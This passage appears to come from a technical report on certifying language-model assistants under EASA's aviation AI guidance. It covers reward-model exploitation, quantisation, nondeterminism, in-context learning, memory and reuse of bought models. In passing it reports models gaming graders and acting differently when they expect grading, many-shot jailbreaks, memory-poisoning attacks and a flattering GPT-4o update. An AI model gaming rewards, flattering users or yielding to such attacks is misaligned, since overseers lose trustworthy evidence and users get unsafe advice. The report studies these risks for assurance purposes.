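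That describes the first half of RLHF well. The comparisons are a data set, the raters are annotators, and careless rating has familiar remedies, such as better instructions and second opinions.

The analogy fails once the model starts to adapt to the errors. The share of mislabelled runway images stays fixed during training, and if 1% of the labels are wrong at random, the correct ones largely outweigh them. A program checker might accept only one in 1,000 of a fixed sample of wrong programs. But if the model happens to write the kind of wrong program the checker accepts, training makes that kind more common, and the checker's error rate on the model's output rises even though the checker hasn't changed. Some recipes for reasoning training also leave out the drift penalty, which would limit this effect.

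The error rate an applicant would report for labels can therefore be misleading when applied to rewards. Random disagreement between raters does limited harm, because the model can't learn to exploit an error it can't predict. A consistent preference among raters for confident answers is much more dangerous. A reward that is randomly wrong 16% of the time could be safer than one that is wrong 0.1% of the time in a way the model can find and repeat.

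Developers can fix the exploits they find and train again, as *RL-STPA* did with its agent's reward. This helps with specific exploits but may not help with reward-seeking in general. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates its grader will also score well under the corrected reward, so training cannot penalise the underlying strategy.

### Evidence a developer could offer today

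A frontier developer could still give an authority a fair amount of useful evidence about this phase.

| Part of training | Evidence available now | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Qualifications, instructions, time per comparison, agreement rates, expert rechecks | Mistakes that raters and experts share |
| Reward model | Accuracy on comparisons of the latest model's answers | Answers that appear only later in training |
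| Checker | Expert review of passing attempts and a second, stricter checker | Exploits that get past both |
| Environment | Records of access, and deliberate attempts to cheat | Exploits that only a more capable model would find |
| Resulting model | Tests of performance and conduct across the product's ODD | Behaviour that depends on whether the model expects a grader |

To test the checker, the developer could have experts read a random sample of passing attempts from the end of training, when any exploit has had the most time to spread. If they read 3,000 and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the passing attempts from that stage involve cheating they would recognise. At 15 minutes per attempt, this takes 750 hours.

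A stricter checker that the developer never used in training could cover far more attempts. Suppose 50% of the model's programs pass the ordinary checker at the start of training and 47% pass the stricter one, and by the end 90% pass the ordinary checker and 78% pass the stricter one. The gap has grown from 3 percentage points to 12, which suggests that part of the apparent progress came from exploiting the ordinary checker.

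The developer could also repeat the experiment with invented documents on its own final model. Each copy in that study trained on about 20 million tokens, so the experiment would cost little. The supplier of the mechanic's assistant usually couldn't do this, because it would need to fine-tune the model. Stating a grader's preference in the instructions is a poor substitute, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test.

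With good records, reviewers would catch a different class of error. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists mistakes such as exposing the model's written reasoning to grading pressure and training directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run. EASA's configuration management objective suits mistakes like these, because reviewers can find them by checking what went into each run.

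For the mechanic's assistant at DAL D, tests of the model's conduct within the ODD may be enough, provided the mechanic actually checks the answers. At a higher DAL, the authority would probably also want evidence that the model's good conduct doesn't depend on its expecting to be graded. Experiments like those of Højmark and colleagues are a promising way to get this evidence, but so far they cover only a few models and mostly programming tasks.

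## Whether the deployed model is still the model that was tested

After training, engineers convert the model's parameters to another format, often reduce their precision, and run them on other computers inside a larger product. In the second V of the W-shaped process, the applicant has to show that the model still behaves as it did in its tests.

### From the frozen model to the target platform

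The applicant first writes requirements for the implementation (IMP-01). These cover execution time, memory and how far the converted model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. The applicant then validates these requirements and the model's description (IMP-02), and passes any new requirements to the team that assesses the system's safety (IMP-03).

After the conversion and build (IMP-04 and IMP-05), the applicant verifies that the model still has its chosen properties (IMP-06). The applicant also assesses how the training computer differs from the one used for verification (IMP-07), though EASA waives this if all verification is done on the target platform. The applicant then repeats the first V's tests on the converted model and checks that nothing is missing (IMP-08 to IMP-12).

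An optimisation belongs in this V only if it leaves the model's behaviour and performance unchanged, within the stated tolerances. Otherwise, the applicant must return to learning verification under LM-06. The choice of number format could be treated either way, since EASA lists fixed-point arithmetic among the allowable optimisations but gives quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, as an example under LM-06.

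The number of bits strongly affects how much quantisation changes a parameter. Suppose an engineer stores parameters between −1 and 1 as 8-bit integers. The step between neighbouring values is 2/255, so a parameter of 0.300 becomes 0.298. With 4 bits the step is 2/15, and the same parameter becomes 0.267. Cima and colleagues warn that quantising after training "fundamentally changes the model" and suggest quantising during training instead.

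### What changes before a frontier model reaches its users

EASA's text doesn't mention most of the changes a frontier model goes through, but its rule suggests where they belong.

| Change | Where it probably belongs |
|---|---|
| Removing parts used only in training | Implementation |
| Converting the file format | Implementation, within a tolerance |
| Processing several users' requests as one batch | Implementation, if the applicant can state a tolerance |
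| Reducing numerical precision | Implementation if behaviour doesn't change, otherwise LM-06 |
| Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one | The whole first V, because the result is a new model |
| Routing requests among several models | Learning verification for each model, plus tests of the router |
| Changing the sampling settings | Learning verification |
| Adding a system prompt (the product's standing instructions), filters or tools | Learning verification, then tests of the whole component |

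LM-06 is about optimising the model, so an applicant could argue that it doesn't cover prompts or sampling settings. But changing these can affect the answers more than changing the number format does. Sampling at temperature T makes each token's probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at T = 1. If the model gives the right torque value a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10% at T = 1, the wrong value's probability falls to 1.2% at T = 0.5. Test results at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

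### A tolerance for pixels and a tolerance for text

Suppose the trained runway network puts a corner at pixel 203.0 and the converted network puts it at 203.4. If the tolerance is 1 pixel, the conversion passes on this image. If the two networks agree to within 1 pixel on every image and the trained network is never more than 5 pixels off, the converted network is never more than 6 pixels off.

Engineers could also set a tolerance on the scores a language model computes for each possible next token, but a change within that tolerance can still alter the answer. Suppose the mechanic's assistant can start its answer with "Replace", which scores 12.004, or "Inspect", which scores 12.000. If conversion raises the score for "Inspect" to 12.005, the change is within a tolerance of 0.01, but the assistant now begins with "Inspect" and goes on to describe an inspection. If a change like this flips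 one token in 1,000, a 300-token answer has a 26% chance of changing somewhere.

The same thing can happen without any conversion. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes sending a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so the model should always have picked the most likely token, but it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

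A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines traced this to batching, rather than to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers often blame. The server's software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

The company rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had not put much effort into optimising the new code.

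Thinking Machines achieved exact equality between the trained and the converted model during reinforcement learning, which Cima and colleagues had called "likely unreachable". In reinforcement learning, the software that generates answers normally rounds differently from the software that updates the model. Training went smoothly when the company made the arithmetic identical, but the reward collapsed partway through when it left the mismatch uncorrected. The equality can fail on a different processor or software version, and quantising the finished model would break it.

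### Quantisation can preserve accuracy and change refusals

Quantisation often reduces accuracy only slightly, but its effect on safety behaviour is less predictable. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small open chat models with their quantised copies. In one test, the models received harmful requests along with the first few words of a compliant reply. The 8-bit copies matched the original's reply token for token in only 7% to 35% of cases. A judge model's verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of requests, but these changes largely cancelled out, so the overall rates of harmful replies hardly changed.

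Two of the 4-bit copies did shift, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies in that test rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop wasn't a clear improvement.

To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, and their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift. The shift therefore depends on how the parameters happened to round, so an applicant can't predict it from the number of bits.

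Ordinary quality checks may miss such shifts. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, quality held up or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose score for similarity to reference texts rose by 8 points.

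Both studies used models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and frontier models may well be less fragile. But the results are a good reason to choose the properties for IMP-06 carefully. For the mechanic's assistant, these should include declining to give a torque value when the manual doesn't contain one. The supplier would have to test this separately, because a high score on answerable questions is weak evidence that the assistant will decline unanswerable ones.

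### Faults that tests didn't catch

A model can also change in service by accident. InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's report on three faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some of the output of three models for between four and nine days.
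- A compiler bug disrupted the step that picks out the likeliest tokens, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident page, adds Opus 3 to the affected models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, which made users' complaints hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's statement that infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

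IMP-06 is meant to catch errors like the compiler bug, where the parameters were fine but the software ran them incorrectly. However, a test before release would not have caught a routing error that appeared later. An aircraft computer runs one approved configuration until somebody installs another, but a cloud service can change from hour to hour.

In spring 2026 the quality of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, dropped although the servers that run the models were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The new line passed weeks of internal testing, but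 one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

An applicant that treated only the parameters as "the model" would have missed all three. The configuration it controls under CM-01 should therefore include the system prompt, the reasoning setting and the code that assembles the model's input. Information retained from earlier use raises further questions, even when none of these change.

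### Hardware that its makers won't explain

Frontier models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips. EASA admits that its hardware guidance has a gap concerning the complex ways tasks on these chips interfere with each other and the chips' non-deterministic processing. It says under IMP-05 that the chips will need their own guidance.

Daedalean prefers FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure, to GPUs, for reasons it gives in an appendix to its second report with EASA. GPU makers treat much of the information an applicant needs as a trade secret, and Daedalean couldn't get enough of it even after signing the necessary legal agreements. The makers also rarely publish lists of known faults. One AMD chip depends on about 650 kilobytes of the maker's own binary code, which affects how the chip manages power and schedules work. Two chips sold as the same product can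 differ in timing, because the maker may have disabled different defective regions in each.

Switching to FPGAs would be hard for a frontier model, mainly because of the memory bandwidth it needs. Daedalean's networks needed 2 to 5 trillion operations a second for each camera. A 70-billion-parameter model that writes 30 tokens a second for one user needs about 4.2 trillion, at two operations per parameter per token. But it also has to read all its parameters for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, that is about 2.1 terabytes a second, which requires the kind of memory found in data-centre chips.

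The mechanic's assistant can avoid much of this by running on the ground, where a late answer is usually only a nuisance. A cockpit assistant would need either a data link, which could fail when the crew needed help, or a certifiable chip with very fast memory.

### What "same behaviour" could mean

Cima and colleagues list several conditions, from strongest to weakest, for calling two versions of a model the same. Some of these conditions suit text better than others.

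| Condition | Runway detector | Mechanic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | Same pixel for every image | Same tokens for every question |
| Close outputs | Within 1 pixel for every image | No obvious measure, since one word can reverse the advice |
| Close on average | Average difference below 0.5 pixels | Nearly the same share of correct answers |
| Preserved property | Never places the runway outside the image | Never gives a torque value missing from the manual |

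Identical outputs are most useful for detecting accidental changes. If the supplier has made its server repeatable, it can record the answers to a few hundred questions and repeat the questions every day. Any difference in the answers means that something has changed. In Anthropic's worst hour, 16% of requests were misrouted. At that rate, if the routing were random, 20 repeated questions would have a 97% chance of including at least one misrouted request. The supplier would need a separate record for each type of hardware.

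Planned changes should be assessed by comparing averages, because even a harmless change will alter many answers. Suppose the supplier asks the old and new versions the same 2,000 questions, and 60 answers go from right to wrong while 50 go from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 0.5. Even a fall of 1.5 points would be within a tolerance of 2 points. A mechanic should still read the 60 new errors, since they might all concern the same pump.

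Preserved properties come closest to what a safety assessment needs, and a program can check some of them on every answer. They cover only what the supplier thought to list, so they work best alongside a comparison of averages.

### How far engineering effort goes

This half of the W scales to frontier models better than the first. Cima and colleagues recommend that applicants verify on the final platform any property they can't confidently carry over from training. They worry that an aircraft computer may be too slow to process a large data set, but a data centre is fast enough. A supplier that tests the assistant through the service its customers will use is already testing the converted model, with its reduced precision and system prompt, so the statistical bound from the test set applies directly to that version.

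A supplier that runs an open model on its own servers could do nearly all of this today. It could freeze the parameters, software and prompts, accept slower answers to make them repeatable, and rerun its tests before every update. A supplier that rents a model over the internet can't freeze the developer's servers, so it would need a contract that fixes the precision, serving software and hidden instructions as well as the model's name, and requires notice before any of them changes. For use on board an aircraft, even a cooperative developer couldn't supply the missing information about the GPUs, because it belongs to the chip makers. Daedalean saw no economic incentive for them to release it, given how few chips aviation buys.

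## Learning after approval through context and memory

Asking the mechanic's assistant the same questions every day can reveal an accidental change. This helps less if the assistant is designed to change by picking up facts and habits from its users.

### The rule against learning in service

In Issue 2, EASA limits its guidance to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. Under LM-02, the applicant should confirm that the system has "no capability of online learning". The glossary defines online learning as learning during operations, where the model's parameters are "updated continuously" using in-service data. EASA says it won't accept online learning applications at this stage.

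Newer documents don't seem to change this. Neither EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 nor its announcement of Proposed Issue 3 mentions online learning. Proposed Issue 3 does add reinforcement learning, but that wouldn't lift the exclusion by itself, since a developer can train an agent in a simulator and freeze it before approval. Applicants should probably assume that the exclusion still stands.

The argument for the rule is that test evidence applies only to the configuration tested. If the runway detector adjusted its parameters after every landing, by spring its approval would rest on tests of a network that no longer existed. Updates made during a snowy winter might also have overwritten much of what it had learned about summer light. An airline with 100 aircraft would have 100 different detectors, so an incident on one would reveal little about the other 99.

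EASA waives LM-02 for ready-made models that the applicant didn't train, so the supplier of the mechanic's assistant wouldn't formally have to give the confirmation that LM-02 otherwise requires. The general restriction to frozen models would still apply.

### Four kinds of change

EASA's definition describes parameter updates in service. In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task from examples or instructions in its input, while its parameters stay the same. Persistent memory is information that a product stores in one session and gives to the model in a later one. In a provider update, the company that runs the model replaces it or changes its settings, sometimes without telling customers.

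| Change | Do parameters change? | Does behaviour change? | Does it outlast the session? | Does EASA's definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates in service | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| In-context learning | No | Yes | No | No |
| Persistent memory | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provider update | Usually | Often | Yes | Only if the provider keeps training on data from service |

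EASA's definition depends on how a system changes, not on how long the change lasts, which can lead to strange results. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had a language model briefly retrain itself on the examples in each visual puzzle before answering, which made it up to six times as accurate. The definition arguably excludes this technique, even if the product discards the new parameters after each puzzle, but allows an assistant to keep notes that influence its advice for years.

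### How a frozen model learns from its input

A language model's output depends on its parameters and its context, which is all the text it receives with a request. Approval can fix the parameters, but the context changes with each request. If a mechanic shows the assistant three fault reports that use an airline's abbreviations, the assistant may read a fourth report correctly.

Attention, a central operation in these models, makes this possible. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each earlier token it computes a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The examples therefore affect the calculation somewhat like parameters, but only while they remain in the context.

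*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) makes a stronger claim about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It hypothesizes that a transformer carries out gradient descent (the procedure that normally adjusts parameters in training) on a small temporary model while computing an output.

Linear regression gives the simplest case. Suppose the context contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the temporary model predicts y = w·x. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, gives

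w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is then

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

A simplified attention layer computes the same sum if its keys are the xᵢ, its values are the yᵢ and its query is x, with η as a scaling factor. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, w is 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. The layer has learned the doubling rule without any change to its parameters.

It's less clear that large language models work this way. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that the empirical support comes from models trained on random linear regression problems, and that it's hard to define mathematically what learning gradient descent would mean for general functions.

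*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) objects that the earlier experiments trained models specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models pick up this ability from ordinary text. It also found that the order of the examples affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones on the usual measures of similarity to gradient descent. High scores on those measures are therefore weak evidence that in-context learning works by gradient descent.

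If the hypothesis were true of frontier models, a system with "no capability of online learning" would be running a kind of training algorithm on every request. But an authority doesn't have to settle whether the hypothesis is true, because it can measure how much the context changes the answers.

### How far examples can move a model

Adding examples to a model's prompt can raise or lower its accuracy. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on predicting the last word of a passage. It scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several.

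Later models can use far more examples. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that performance kept improving as the number of examples grew into the thousands on many tasks with a large number of possible labels. Choosing among 400 fault codes would be such a task. Fine-tuning needed more data than in-context learning, but could do better once it had enough.

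The benefit of adding examples to the context varies between tasks. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found that more examples improved classification and summarisation but had no clear effect on translation or reasoning. The best models did well with up to 64,000 tokens when they only needed to find the most similar examples. When the task required understanding all the examples together, many models got much worse at 16,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports tests on 18 datasets. Where the available examples didn't fill the context, adding artificially generated ones improved performance by 5%.

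Current models handle long contexts better than these did, so the limits have probably changed. Enough examples in the context can also override associations from pretraining. In 2024, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues swapped the meanings of the labels in a sentiment task. With only a few examples, the model did much worse than with the normal labels, but with many it did nearly as well.

Learning from context can also weaken safety training. Anthropic reported in 2024 that models became more likely to comply with harmful requests as the prompt included more invented dialogues in which an assistant complied. Its tests used up to 256 dialogues. The supplier of the mechanic's assistant should therefore test long sessions as well as single questions.

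### How assistants remember

In-context learning normally ends with the session, but many products now carry information into later sessions. Since April 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations as well as a list of saved facts. In September 2025, Anthropic released a memory tool for developers that lets its model create, edit and delete files in a folder. The developer stores the folder, so a supplier that used the tool could inspect every entry.

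Memory systems usually write notes during or after a task. When a new request arrives, the software looks for relevant notes, often by comparing vectors that represent meaning, and adds them to the context. If the notes become too long, a model condenses them, and a detail such as "only when the oil is cold" can get lost. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping that detail, the chance that it remains after 20 rewrites is about 36%.

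There is good evidence that memory can help. Anthropic reported that its memory tool, combined with automatic removal of outdated context, improved performance by 39% on an internal test of complex search tasks. Removing outdated context alone improved it by 29%, so memory accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

In October 2025, Qizheng Zhang and colleagues described an agent that kept rewriting its accumulated notes. At one point the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. The researchers' method instead adds and edits individual entries, and it improved results on agent tasks by 10.6% on average.

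Mistakes stored in an agent's memory can also spread to later tasks. Zidi Xiong and colleagues found in 2025 that when a new task resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce a similar output, even if the stored output was wrong. Adding entries to memory selectively and deleting bad ones improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points compared with storing everything.

An attacker may need to alter very few entries to corrupt an agent's memory. In 2024, Zhaorun Chen and colleagues altered less than 0.1% of the entries in agents' memories or reference documents. Their attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, while ordinary performance fell by 1% or less. EASA already asks applicants to consider data poisoning under IS-01, but its example check takes place before the model enters service, and an attacker could corrupt a memory at any time after that.

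### Whether a memory is learning or just data

A critic of EASA's definition could argue that a frozen model with a memory is effectively a learning system. Regulators worry about learning in service because it makes behaviour depend on data that nobody reviewed before approval. A memory can have the same effect, and whether the information is stored in parameters or in a file is an engineering choice.

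Some very simple systems learn just by storing examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no parameters to adjust. It stores labelled examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar one. Language models may use long contexts in a similar way, since Bertsch and colleagues found that the gains from many examples didn't depend on processing them all together.

An applicant could argue that memory is only input data, so it belongs in the ODD. Aircraft already carry data that affect what their systems do. For example, airlines update the navigation databases in flight management systems every 28 days, and nobody regards this as the software learning. The applicant could specify the number, age and type of stored notes, and then test the assistant across that range.

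To test each position, suppose the mechanic's assistant keeps notes on an aircraft from one flight to the next. After one flight, the crew report a low hydraulic quantity warning. A mechanic inspects the system and finds a faulty sensor, and the assistant records the cause. The warning returns after each of the next four flights. Each time, the assistant retrieves its notes and suggests the sensor is at fault, the mechanic accepts this without a full inspection, and the assistant adds another note. It now has five notes giving the same cause, but only the first is based on an inspection of the system.

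Average accuracy could improve while this was happening. Suppose 90 out of 100 such warnings come from faulty sensors and 10 from real leaks. Without notes, the assistant correctly identifies 85% of each. With the notes, it attributes every warning to a faulty sensor, so its overall accuracy rises to 90% but it misses every leak.

This example supports the critic, since retraining on the same five reports could have taught the model the same bad habit. It also shows a limit of the comparison with navigation databases. A database entry has a fixed format and comes from an outside source, whereas the assistant's notes are free text that can work like an instruction, and they partly reflect its own earlier advice. Over time, the assistant's notes may become quite different from the ones the supplier tested it with.

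The supplier can still catch the problem under the ODD approach by testing for it. It could ask the assistant the same questions with an empty memory, with notes from a supervised trial, and with notes that point to the wrong cause. It could also require every stored cause to include a record of the inspection that confirmed it. With those controls, it is reasonable to treat memory as data. If the assistant can write anything to memory and later act on it, an authority should treat the memory as learning in service, even though the parameters never change.

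### When the provider changes the model

A provider can change the assistant much more by updating the model than the assistant's own notes do. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less responsive to instructions to reason step by step.

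In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, although the company's tests before release had looked good. OpenAI said that memory of the user made the flattery worse in some cases. A supplier that tested the model with an empty memory could have missed this effect.

In its September 2026 paper, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. Issue 2 sets out which objectives apply again when an approved model moves to a new installation, function, development environment or target computer. LM-01 to LM-15 apply again after a change of development environment, but not after a change of target computer. A provider's retrained model doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The supplier should treat it as a replacement and repeat the tests, because it may behave differently under the same product name.

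A provider that trained each new version on mechanics' conversations would also reintroduce online learning, one version at a time. The supplier's contract should therefore specify whether the provider may train on data collected in service.

### Rules an authority could adopt

Clearing the memory after every session would fit the present rule best. The supplier would still have to limit session length and test the longest sessions it allows, but mistakes couldn't carry over in the assistant's memory. Mechanics would lose some convenience, though much of the aircraft's history is in its technical log. Mistakes could still bypass the rule through that log if a mechanic copies in an unconfirmed diagnosis from the assistant and the assistant reads it the next day.

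Another option is to approve the contents of the memory as configuration data under CM-01, with a version number and a record of every change. If the assistant proposed four notes a week for each of 50 aircraft, a reviewer spending three minutes on each note would need ten hours a week to check all 200. The supplier could then release the approved notes in batches and repeat its tests before each release. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 3 allows "shadow operations" that gather real-world data, and a supplier could use these to try out a batch before mechanics see its effects. This process would delay new notes, so one about tonight's fault wouldn't be available tomorrow morning.

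Medical device regulators offer a more flexible model. Since 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes along with a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices with AI, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. A manufacturer that stays within the approved plan doesn't need a new submission for each change. The plan can also allow a device to adapt differently at different hospitals, much as the assistant's notes would differ between aircraft.

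For the mechanic's assistant, a plan might allow notes with only four fields: the fault code, the confirmed cause, the date and the inspection record. Each aircraft could have at most 20 notes, each expiring after 90 days. The assistant couldn't store new procedures, torque values or instructions about when to consult the manual. The supplier would run the same tests every week and restore the last approved memory if performance fell too far. It would have to set the alarm threshold carefully, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

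EASA already accepts some adaptation within limits. Under EXP-14, a system may adjust the level of detail in its explanations within "a predefined envelope set by design". Under HF-09, operators may tailor how some systems share tasks with people. Extending this to facts that influence a diagnosis would be a much bigger step, but four fixed fields are narrow enough to test.

Such a plan does not suit free-form notes, because nobody can describe in advance what they will contain. For the mechanic's assistant, it is probably best to pre-approve the structured notes and have a person review anything else before it enters the memory. A cockpit assistant should start with a cleared memory, since a crew in flight has less chance to check its advice.

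Provider updates are even harder to approve in advance. The supplier could write the test protocol but couldn't describe the planned changes, because only the provider knows what it will change, and it may not have decided yet. The supplier would have to keep using the old version until the new one had passed the full set of tests, which is possible only if the provider keeps the old version available that long.

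## Building aviation and other safety-critical systems on a bought foundation model

The supplier of the mechanic's assistant depends on the model's developer for much more than notice of updates. The developer chose the training data, ran the training and knows what went wrong. EASA expected applicants to build on models they hadn't trained themselves, though it probably had smaller ones in mind. The rules in Issue 2 for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) models, including open-source ones, set out what the applicant must demonstrate itself and what it may take from the developer's documents.

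### What the applicant still has to show

Before building anything, the applicant assesses the impact of reusing the model (RU-01). EASA wants the applicant to compare the model's intended behaviour, operational design domain and performance with what the new product needs. It also considers the licence, the required development level, and whether the documentation is adequate for the assurance level.

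A model's licence alone can rule it out. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3 prohibits uses that risk death or injury, including operating "transportation technologies". A company that built a cockpit assistant on Llama 3 might breach the licence even if the assistant worked well.

Comparing ODDs is easiest when the model has a fairly narrow job. To transcribe air traffic control radio, EASA's MLEAP research project used Airbus's own models and an open-source speech recogniser from Facebook, trained mainly on audiobooks. According to EASA's slides, the system must cope with background noise, fast speech, and French and Chinese accents, so the two domains differ. Airbus's radio recordings came to 150 hours, and the four outside collections to about 34. In 2022, Juan Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues found that recognisers of this type, fine-tuned on air traffic recordings, made 20% to 40%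 fewer word errors than older systems. Bought speech models can therefore be a good starting point, even when they don't fit the domain as sold.

General benchmarks are a poor guide to how language models perform in aviation. *Pre-Flight* (2026) tests them with 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations, regulations and general aviation knowledge. The best model scored 82.7%, up from roughly 75% in early 2025. With 300 questions, that score is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. A small, informal quiz of aviation professionals suggested that experts would score about 95%. The mechanic's assistant would have access to the manual when answering, so its supplier would still need a separate test.

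Under RU-02, the applicant analyses the model's functions to confirm that they suit the product's requirements and architecture. Under RU-03, the applicant analyses the functions it won't use and prepares to deactivate them.

The applicant only needs to build a test set, so EASA drops the independence objective, DM-06. Contamination remains a problem because DM-07 still bans shared data points.

### Downloaded, ready-made and fine-tuned models

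EASA divides commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) models into those the applicant must convert for its own hardware (category 1) and those supplied as a working inference model, for example in a software library verified on a target platform (category 2). If a model is fine-tuned, the transfer-learning rule applies, and the training objectives therefore apply too.

| Objectives | Downloaded and converted | Ready to run | Fine-tuned |
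|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Test set only | Test set only | Training, validation and test sets |
| Requirements for the learning process (LM-02) | Waived | Waived | Applies |
| Training evidence (LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11) | Developer's documents | Developer's documents | Applicant's own evidence |
| Trained model verification (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15) | Applies | Waived | Applies |
| Implementation (IMP-01 to IMP-05) | Applies | Waived | Applies |
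| Inference model verification (IMP-06 to IMP-11) | Applies | Applies | Applies |

An open model that the supplier runs on its own servers fits the first column. A model rented over the internet is closest to the second but fits it only loosely, because the target platform belongs to the developer and can change. The supplier also can't make the comparison that IMP-06 requires between the running model and the trained one, because it has access only to the running one.

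These rules give suppliers an incentive to leave the model's parameters unchanged. Suppose a supplier has 5,000 old fault reports. If it fine-tunes the model on them, it must show that the reports are complete, representative and correctly labelled, and that the training is repeatable. If it puts 50 of them in the system prompt instead, it stays under the COTS rules, even though the prompt may change the assistant's behaviour just as much. An authority should probably review the 50 examples even in that case.

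### What the developer's documents contain

Frontier developers publish model cards or longer system cards, which report benchmark scores, safety tests and known limitations. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model a description of its intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, and input and output formats, as well as the type and origin of the training data and how they curated it. Developers must also give authorities more detail about the training on request. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training data.

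| Objective | What EASA asks for | What a frontier developer typically provides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RU-01 | Compatible ODD and performance | Intended uses, prohibited uses and benchmark scores | Operating parameters with ranges |
| LM-03 | Evidence about the training environment | A general description of hardware and software | Qualification of the training tools |
| LM-04 | A generalisation bound | Nothing | The whole bound, though the supplier's test set can provide one |
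| LM-05 | Training results | A few summary figures | Training curves and logs |
| LM-06 | A record of optimisations that may affect behaviour | Very little | Precision, distillation and routing |
| LM-07, LM-08 and LM-11 | Repeatability, bias, variance and stability | Nothing for the largest models | Repeated training runs |
| CM-01 | Controlled versions of the model and its documents | Version names and retirement dates | Changes to serving software and hidden instructions |

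When the documents are insufficient, EASA applies the training objectives to the applicant. That is workable for LM-04, but LM-11 requires the applicant to study the stability of somebody else's training algorithm, which can't be done without retraining the model. Read literally, LM-11 would block a product based on a frontier model, even if the authority treated pretraining as unsupervised and so dropped LM-07. An authority could make an exception at DAL D, since RU-01 lets the documentation requirements depend on the assurance level.

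According to Standard Intelligence, an unsigned online guide to complying with the AI Act, the company that builds a high-risk system carries the compliance duties, while the model's developer controls the information and has commercial reasons to withhold it. Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement that gives the builder the information and technical access it needs. But Article 108 brings only Chapter III, Section 2 into aviation law, and Article 25 is in Section 3. An aviation supplier would probably have to negotiate for anything beyond the general documentation.

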